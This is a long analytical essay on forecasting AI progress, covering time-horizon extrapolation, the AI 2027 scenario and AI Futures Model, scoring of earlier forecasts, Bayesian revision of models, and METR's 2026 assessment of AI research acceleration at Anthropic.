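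Some forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the last, which makes the trend superexponential. Todd gives the usual reason, which is that the planning and error-correction that get an AI through a task of several weeks should also get it through one of several months, so later doublings should be easier. One of his readers replied that people don't work like this, since a junior developer who can deliver a major feature over a few weeks is still far from able to guide a million-line project over several years.

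The choice has a large effect. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the seven doublings above take 21 months instead of 28. The total time for infinitely many doublings is only 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve of this kind. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique, objecting that the curve had weak support and forced an early date almost regardless of the evidence fed into it. For example, if today's horizon were one minute instead of 16 hours, it would be nearly a thousand times shorter. On a plain exponential with four-month doublings, the work-year horizon would then arrive about 40 months later. On the steepening curve, it would arrive only 12 months later.

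When METR measured GPT-5, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that its time horizon was 25 minutes at 80% success. A commenter pointed out that the steep curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025, and could not see how any model would get there in time. None did, but Mythos Preview reached about four hours only a few months later. The curve missed by too little for this to refute it, but a fast exponential would fit the result equally well.

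Lifland accepted several of titotal's technical points and revised the model. He and his colleagues kept the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth because, they argued, an AI better than people at tasks of every length has in effect an infinite time horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. That is a reason to expect such growth eventually, but it doesn't establish that it has started, and the near-term date depends on whether it has.

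The forecasters had never simply adopted the model's output. When the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes he couldn't identify. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

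### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's newer model tries to represent the causes of progress instead of extending a single trend line. Its central quantity is effective compute, or training compute adjusted for better software. If improved algorithms let a company reach the same capability with a third of the operations, its effective compute has tripled. The project converts effective compute into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. In August 2026, the project put the leading score at 161, rising by 15 points a year.

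The simulation then goes round a loop:

1. AI at a given level of capability does some share of the coding at the leading company, which adds to the work of its human engineers.
2. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running, determines how much the company learns from each one.
4. The company uses what it has learned to train a better model, which does more of the coding and later more of the choosing.

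In the August version, software improvements have no effect until the company has trained a model with them, which makes very fast take-offs less likely.

The need to run experiments limits how much faster coding can speed up AI progress. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, since the supply of compute stays the same. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) thinks that the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but that compute could still become the constraint later. Such a constraint matters most once AI has automated coding, because whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on the strength of the feedback loop between better AI and faster research.

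The model's authors must specify how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs before they can use the model to derive a date. They originally based this number on the time horizon. In August 2026 they added estimates based on coding uplift and revenue, and each author now weights the three methods.

**Coding uplift.** Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 2 means twice as fast. Lifland and colleagues assume in a simple version that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The wait is then

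*D* × log₂((*u*\* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

where *u* is uplift today, *u*\* is uplift at the Automated Coder and *D* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates are 2, 20 and five months. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
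| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |

Present-day uplift is the most troublesome input. The 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the 1.04 and 1.2 are the ends of the range in a METR study. METR thought its numbers were too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Todd doubts the survey because an earlier METR study found that engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

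Growth in uplift is also hard to measure. Kokotajlo starts from a rise in Anthropic's survey results from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. He discounts the result, partly in deference to colleagues who think growth is slower. Epoch AI instead had AI judges estimate how long each contribution to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the work done in 8% of contributor-days would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

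**Revenue.** The paper also relates the ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points. It predicts that this will slow and assumes current growth of five to seven times a year. Deriving a date from this trend still requires guessing how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. The trend may also be misleading. Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing much faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger part of the total.

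All three ways of setting the requirement gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement deserves only a little weight, because one person chose the inputs to all three and all three rely on the same projection of effective compute. The AI Futures Project notes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

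The three authors' final forecasts also differ from one another far more than Kokotajlo's three results do. All three are for the arrival of the Automated Coder, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median in August was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, with an interval running to 2050, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an interval running to 2070. Lifland added time for errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead found the model overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

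### From benchmarks to real work

A time horizon measures how AI performs on METR's tasks, but a planner needs to know about actual jobs. Anson Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why AI that could do hour-long tasks had automated so little. Most emails take less than an hour, and people still write them. METR acknowledges, in a passage Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring leaves little room for judgement in its tasks. Lee points out that in a real workplace it is sometimes unclear what the task is.

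Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compares AI's performance on real work inside the companies with its expected benchmark results. On real work, he calculates, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He then estimated the same models' 80% horizons on METR's benchmark, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points. These estimates were 33 times the real-work figure for OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google. By the same comparison, the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

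METR and *AI 2027* had anticipated part of the gap in Naam's comparison. METR's task times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate. Todd used a similar conversion from Anthropic's capabilities index to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours for Mythos Preview, but METR's chart later showed four hours.

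A constant gap would only delay the forecast. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so at four months per doubling the delay would be 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains enough to check this roughly. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Taking three and six hours as typical lengths and fitting METR's kind of curve through each pair gives these horizons:

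| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | About a year and a half |

A curve fitted to two points is crude, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, they are close to Naam's 16 minutes, which suggests that he and METR could both be right. Performance on real work at 50% success seems to be improving nearly as fast as on the benchmark, while reliability improves far more slowly. Researchers may be giving agents harder jobs as the agents get better, which would hide some of the progress in reliability. Success also varies by type of work. Agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models.

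The extrapolated date depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from 16 minutes to a work-year takes almost 13 doublings, which would end in early 2031 if each takes four months and in about 2046 if each takes a year and a half.

But an Automated Coder may need far less than a work-year time horizon at 80% reliability on real tasks. An engineer can check an agent's work and send it back, so an unreliable agent can still be very useful. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. Naam's numbers are therefore strong evidence against reading a date off METR's chart, but much weaker evidence against a forecast based on uplift, which measures the effect on real work directly.

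Research taste is harder to test in either way. Lifland and colleagues shifted their forecast towards faster progress in taste after early results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable answers. METR's November update included a task without a verifiable answer, in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of them useful.

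## Scoring earlier forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI until its dates have passed. But forecasters have made many smaller predictions about AI, such as the best score an AI system will get on a test by the end of a year. Enough of these can now be checked to show how wrong people were, and in which direction.

### Questions and scores

Scoring a forecast requires a resolvable question, meaning one about an event that can be checked. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without giving a precise test. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research defined the term precisely enough for the prediction to be checked, and estimated about a 6% chance that it would come true.

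Precise questions can fail too. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, 143 forecasters predicted results up to September 2026. Metaculus annulled the part about FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest section of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, possibly because the test changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a June update dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

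The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, one is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. One of the AI questions was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities below, which the two groups had assigned to that outcome.

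| Forecast | Probability | Brier score, given the gold | Brier score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The experts scored a little better than the superforecasters, but both scored far worse than a forecast of 50% would have. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored better than the experts by less than 0.01.

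Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.090 for saying 10%, 0.096 for saying 2% and 0.100 for saying zero. In general, someone who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

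One bad score proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Calibration has to be judged across many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they call 20% likely should happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares two prediction markets, also finds that pooling forecasts across subjects can hide large differences between those subjects. A platform with a good overall record may therefore still be badly calibrated on AI.

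Comparisons between forecasters are fair only if the questions were equally hard. The Forecasting Research Institute had this problem with the test that Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ForecastBench*. Once entrants were answering different sets of questions, raw Brier scores no longer ranked them properly. The institute now adjusts each score for question difficulty, as it explains in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

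Squaring an error also hides its direction, which a planner needs to know. Averaging a group's forecasts cancels much of the error if half the group expects progress too early and half too late, but not if nearly everyone expects it too late.

### The older record

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. They found little difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, or between predictions that had already failed and those whose dates had not yet passed.

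In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy asked more broadly how accurate forecasts on any subject have been when they looked ten or more years ahead. He concluded that we know very little about this, because he found few past forecasts that could be scored properly. Most were vague or gave no probabilities.

In 2021 Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of what AI would look like up to 2026, and it has held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some misses. For example, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The forecast's success is weak evidence about five-year scenarios in general, since that review comes from one of his later co-authors and people remember the scenario partly because it did well.

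The XPT avoids that kind of selection because the institute fixed the questions beforehand. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. On four AI tests, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. The forecasters expected too much of green energy, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

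Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but even the median did no better than extending the trend. The institute notes that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, where such rules tend to do well.

### Forecasts since 2025

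The institute's monthly panel, LEAP, began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd joined in August 2025 and scores his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table includes LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems.

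| Measure | Todd | Other medians | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | Mostly lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 97% | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 23% | Experts 14% | 33% or 53%, around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | Experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | At least 3 hours 6 minutes by May |
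| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

FrontierMath is the most striking miss, but the forecasts were about the version before the June correction, in which 42% of the problems had errors. Even if nobody could have scored on any of those problems, a model that solves 94% of the corrected set would have solved at least roughly 52% of the whole from the sound problems alone. That is well above Todd's forecast of 32% but below the experts' 75% for 2030, so the experts' miss is less certain than it looks.

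The programming result is also less precise than its percentages suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 33%, which the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and four earlier models had solved three between them. Todd's figure of 53% would be eight of the 15. The experts' forecast was too low on either figure, but only by a few problems.

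METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart on 8 May, while LEAP's survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the model's 80% time horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the longest horizon when the survey began. METR's chart has also shown a figure of about four hours. The lower figure already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year, and the higher one exceeded everyone's except Todd's.

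**Revenue.** The newsletter AI Digest ran a separate survey that asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* attributes part of the gap to the survey's outdated starting figure, which was $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the true figure would still give only $19.2 billion. Todd's forecast for 2026, by contrast, may turn out too high.

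**Open mathematical problems.** In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, and in October it claimed hundreds of other results. The Navier–Stokes solution still lacks formal validation, which Todd thinks could take several years. OpenAI released many of the October results with proofs that a computer can check, and acknowledged that the rest could contain errors. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted something like this in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A cautious scorer would leave the Millennium question open for now, though Marcus's verdict already looks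 hard to defend.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. They slightly underestimated AI use at work. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated progress is too strong for the AI Digest group, most of whom follow AI closely and expect a lot from it. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test, forecasting 62% when the result was 82%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming fixes, forecasting 88% when the result was 80.9%. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue.

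At least one of her forecasts for 2026 was also too cautious. She had expected that AI without special help would not play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May, after months of play, and that Anthropic's Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours.

### Who came closest

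Experts beat superforecasters on the XPT's AI questions, although the two groups scored almost the same over all 38 questions. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions did much worse than either group. On LEAP, experts have expected faster progress than the public on most outcomes, and have been less wrong as a result. But superforecasters aren't always more cautious than experts. In spring 2026, their median year for an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

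Company leaders erred the other way, expecting progress too soon. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. That is generous, because 18 months is three times as long. The same adjustment would turn a five-year forecast into a range of five to 15 years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses among five settled predictions. One miss was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger is anonymous and features the most attention-grabbing claims, which are more likely to fail, so its 20% success rate isn't a fair estimate for leaders in general.

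### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* can't have a Brier score because it tells one detailed story without assigning probabilities to its events. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that vague claims are more likely to come true, but that he and his co-authors thought specific ones were worth working out, even if they were unlikely. Instead of a Brier score, they measured the pace of real events relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means that events are keeping to the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

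For example, the scenario predicted valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after its publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so by this rough measure events moved at a third of the predicted pace.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. The project averaged its results by category, which gave 58% to 66%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and it didn't want those to dominate. Counting all 15 individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

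A forecaster can convert a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's schedule by the pace. In *AI 2027*, AI fully automates coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027. At 58% it would happen in spring 2028, and at 84% in spring 2027. These dates assume no deliberate slowdown. The project settled on mid-2028 because it expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly. Todd gives a higher pace of 70–90%, citing the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues.

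Several of the grades are shaky. The 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one author explained that a figure of 80% for revenue was the average of two grades, one for revenue, which was ahead of schedule, and one for valuation, which was behind. The grade for uplift is low mainly because the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for early 2025 after METR found that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

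A pace score leaves out qualitative predictions. Most of the scenario's were on schedule, but it put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the project now estimates the lead at two months at most. The score also can't test the scenario's most important prediction for planning, that AI takes over its own development in 2027. A perfect score for 2025 would fit either that outcome or steady progress with no take-off.

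### From 18 months to ten years

Many planners need to date events a decade away, but they have about 18 months of scored forecasts to go on. The case for moving long-range dates earlier is that different groups underestimated AI in different years, XPT forecasters in 2022 and LEAP's experts in 2025. Todd also explains why his own forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when at a steady rate of progress it is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes.

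How far to move a date is much less clear. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in ten years, and has just seen 30 months of expected progress happen in 18. The ten years become six if progress keeps outpacing expectations by the same ratio, but nine if the surprise was a single jump. The many separate misses don't settle which is right. Largely the same models raised the scores in mathematics and programming and brought in the revenue, so the misses may be one surprise counted several times.

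Even a well-established bias can be hard to exploit. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studies prediction markets on whether people will achieve their own goals, where traders reliably overestimate the chance of success. A correction fitted to pre-2025 markets improved the Brier score on later markets by only 1.5%.

The opposing view is that errors in forecasting benchmarks don't carry over to forecasts of AI's effects on the world. The sound forecasts for GDP and employment support this view. So does the AI Digest survey, where respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem and the actual figure was about 0.6%. Epoch adds that people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI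 by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

Revenue is the main difficulty for this view. Customers pay for AI because they find it useful or expect to, and forecasts of revenue were off by a factor of two. The GDP forecasts are also a weaker test than they seem, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2032 and someone who expects it never to would both have correctly predicted little change by 2026.

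Forecasters who are accurate over short periods may not be accurate over long ones. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. A ten-year forecast covers a period about 12 times as long as 300 days. In the XPT, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risk, so the most accurate forecasters so far don't share one view of that risk.

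AI forecasters could eventually help. Some developers rerun their systems on past questions using only the information available at the time, which might let them test ten-year forecasts without waiting ten years. But a model trained on recent text may already have the answers in its training data. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also says that researchers don't yet know how much worse these systems do on less conventional questions.

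The record seems strong enough to justify earlier dates for the kinds of milestone that forecasters have repeatedly predicted too late, such as benchmark scores, and perhaps for the Automated Coder. It gives much less reason to shorten the gap between those milestones and transformative AI, which no scored forecast has covered. The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

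## Revising a forecasting model after a surprise

When a forecast is wrong, the forecaster has to work out why before deciding how far to move the date. The AI Futures Project faced this problem in November 2026. Under its August model, the pace of progress that METR then reported at Anthropic was very unlikely. Five days after METR's report, the project moved its forecasts of automated AI research forward, in Kokotajlo's case by about a year.

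### Four responses to a miss

The smallest revision is to change one parameter, such as the doubling time of the time horizon, and keep the rest of the model. This is easy to explain and often correct. But a forecaster can make a model with enough adjustable parameters fit almost any surprise this way, including one that should have led them to abandon the model.

A forecaster can also change the model's structure, by adding a cause that the old version left out or removing one that doesn't seem to operate. Cotra's 2020 calculation had no term for AI speeding up its own development, and changing its growth rates would not have added one. Structural changes can greatly alter long-range forecasts, but they are hard to test because several structures will usually fit the same few years of data.

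Changing the milestone is reasonable when the old one proves ambiguous or less useful for planning. The AI Futures Project has done this more than once, moving from the superhuman coder of *AI 2027* to the slightly weaker Automated Coder, and focusing on the Superhuman AI Researcher in its November update. Forecasters still need to score the old forecast, or the new milestone will hide how far off it was.

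The remaining response is to leave the model unchanged but lower confidence in it as a whole, giving more weight to rival models or to a plain guess. People tend to skip this response, perhaps because it gives them nothing new to publish.

A surprise rarely shows how to revise the model. If AI progress doubles in speed, AI may be helping researchers more than the model assumed, which would call for a higher value for that parameter. Or a company may have found a better training method unrelated to AI assistance, in which case the model omits a cause of progress.

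### How far confidence should fall

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far credence in a model should fall after a surprise, provided they can name a rival model and say what probability each model gave the event. In an invented example, a planner has 90% credence in model A, which gave an event a 4% chance, and 10% credence in model B, which gave it a 30% chance. If the event happens, the planner's credence in model A should fall to about 55%.

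credence in A = (0.90 × 0.04) / (0.90 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.30) = 0.036 / 0.066 ≈ 55%

The planner's confidence in Model A falls from 90% to about 55%. The planner still slightly favors Model A because it started out so much more trusted, but confidence in it is now too low to justify basing the plan on it alone.

The result depends on the rival model. If nobody had written down model B beforehand, the planner might now invent a rival that makes the event look almost certain. A rival that assigned the event a 90% probability would reduce credence in A to 29%. Such a model is easy to build after the event, so a rival should get full credit only if somebody stated its prediction in advance.

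The calculation also assumes that the event definitely happened. If it had not happened, credence in A would have risen to about 93%. If a planner is only 50% sure that it happened, their credence in A should be about 74%, halfway between 55% and 93%. This matters for the AI Futures Project's surprise because METR's estimate was very uncertain.

### From April 2025 to November 2026

The project's published forecasts moved later once and then earlier three times. The table lists Kokotajlo's forecasts, which are usually the earliest, and adds Lifland's where they are for a comparable milestone.

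| Update | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | Forecast when *AI 2027* came out |
| Spring 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | Model's date, plus time for unknown errors |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | New model, with less help from AI before it automates coding |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Faster doubling of the time horizon |
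| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Coding uplift and revenue added as evidence |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | Same evidence, with more time for errors |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Same model, later milestone |
| 10 November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

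The August and November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The December revision was mainly structural. The project switched to the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had. The gap between Kokotajlo's two medians understates that change, because the 2028 median was for AGI and the late 2029 median was for the Automated Coder, which should arrive before AGI.

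By April the authors had new time-horizon measurements. They cut their estimate of the current doubling time, a parameter in the model, from about five and a half months to between four and four and a half, and Kokotajlo's median moved more than a year earlier. The August update then moved it about seven months earlier still.

One judgement can change a forecast as much as all of the new evidence in an update. Suppose a forecaster decides that an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of one work-year instead of three. This removes log₂3, or about 1.6, doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the forecast date becomes about six months earlier, a shift almost as large as Kokotajlo's August revision. If an update lists such judgements separately from new data, readers can see how much of the change came from each.

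Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence that a forecaster is updating too slowly. If the forecaster can tell that the next revision will probably make the date earlier, the date should already be earlier. But three revisions are a small sample, and the December revision moved the date later.

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher sooner than they had in August. Kokotajlo's August forecast was the earliest in the group, and it gave a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They had several reasons for the change, and they call METR's report the biggest.

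### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute figures for many domains, staff numbers, internal surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces the list, which also includes about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests it considered too sensitive.

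KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. METR accepts free access to the companies' models, so it is independent of Anthropic but not entirely detached from it.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

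Unreleased models affect the result. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card it published with Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate.

METR's overall judgement allows a wider range than its statistical interval. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. They still disagreed with one another after seeing the evidence, and were less sure how the acceleration carried over to broader, vaguer tasks.

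METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this acceleration by scaling up training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the change began.

Progress has accelerated before for reasons other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Human researchers can produce a burst of progress by finding a better way to train models. A forecaster can't tell such a burst from the effect of AI assistance on a graph of benchmark scores, so the 80% has to rest on other evidence.

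The public part of that evidence is weak. In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji reactions to report how much faster the latest model made their own work. The reported speed-up reached 12 times in October, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, because people answered with little effort and a speed-up in one person's work doesn't mean the company speeds up by the same amount. In May, it had made similar criticisms of an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Interviewees also said that AI was mostly assisting researchers, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

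Most of the stronger evidence is in material that Anthropic redacted from the full report of about 100 pages. METR's agreement with Anthropic still allowed it to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. So a forecaster who uses the 80% is relying on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

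METR lists reasons the acceleration could be smaller or larger than it looks. It could be smaller because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. It could be larger because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the AECI has sometimes lagged behind the models' effects on real work.

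METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

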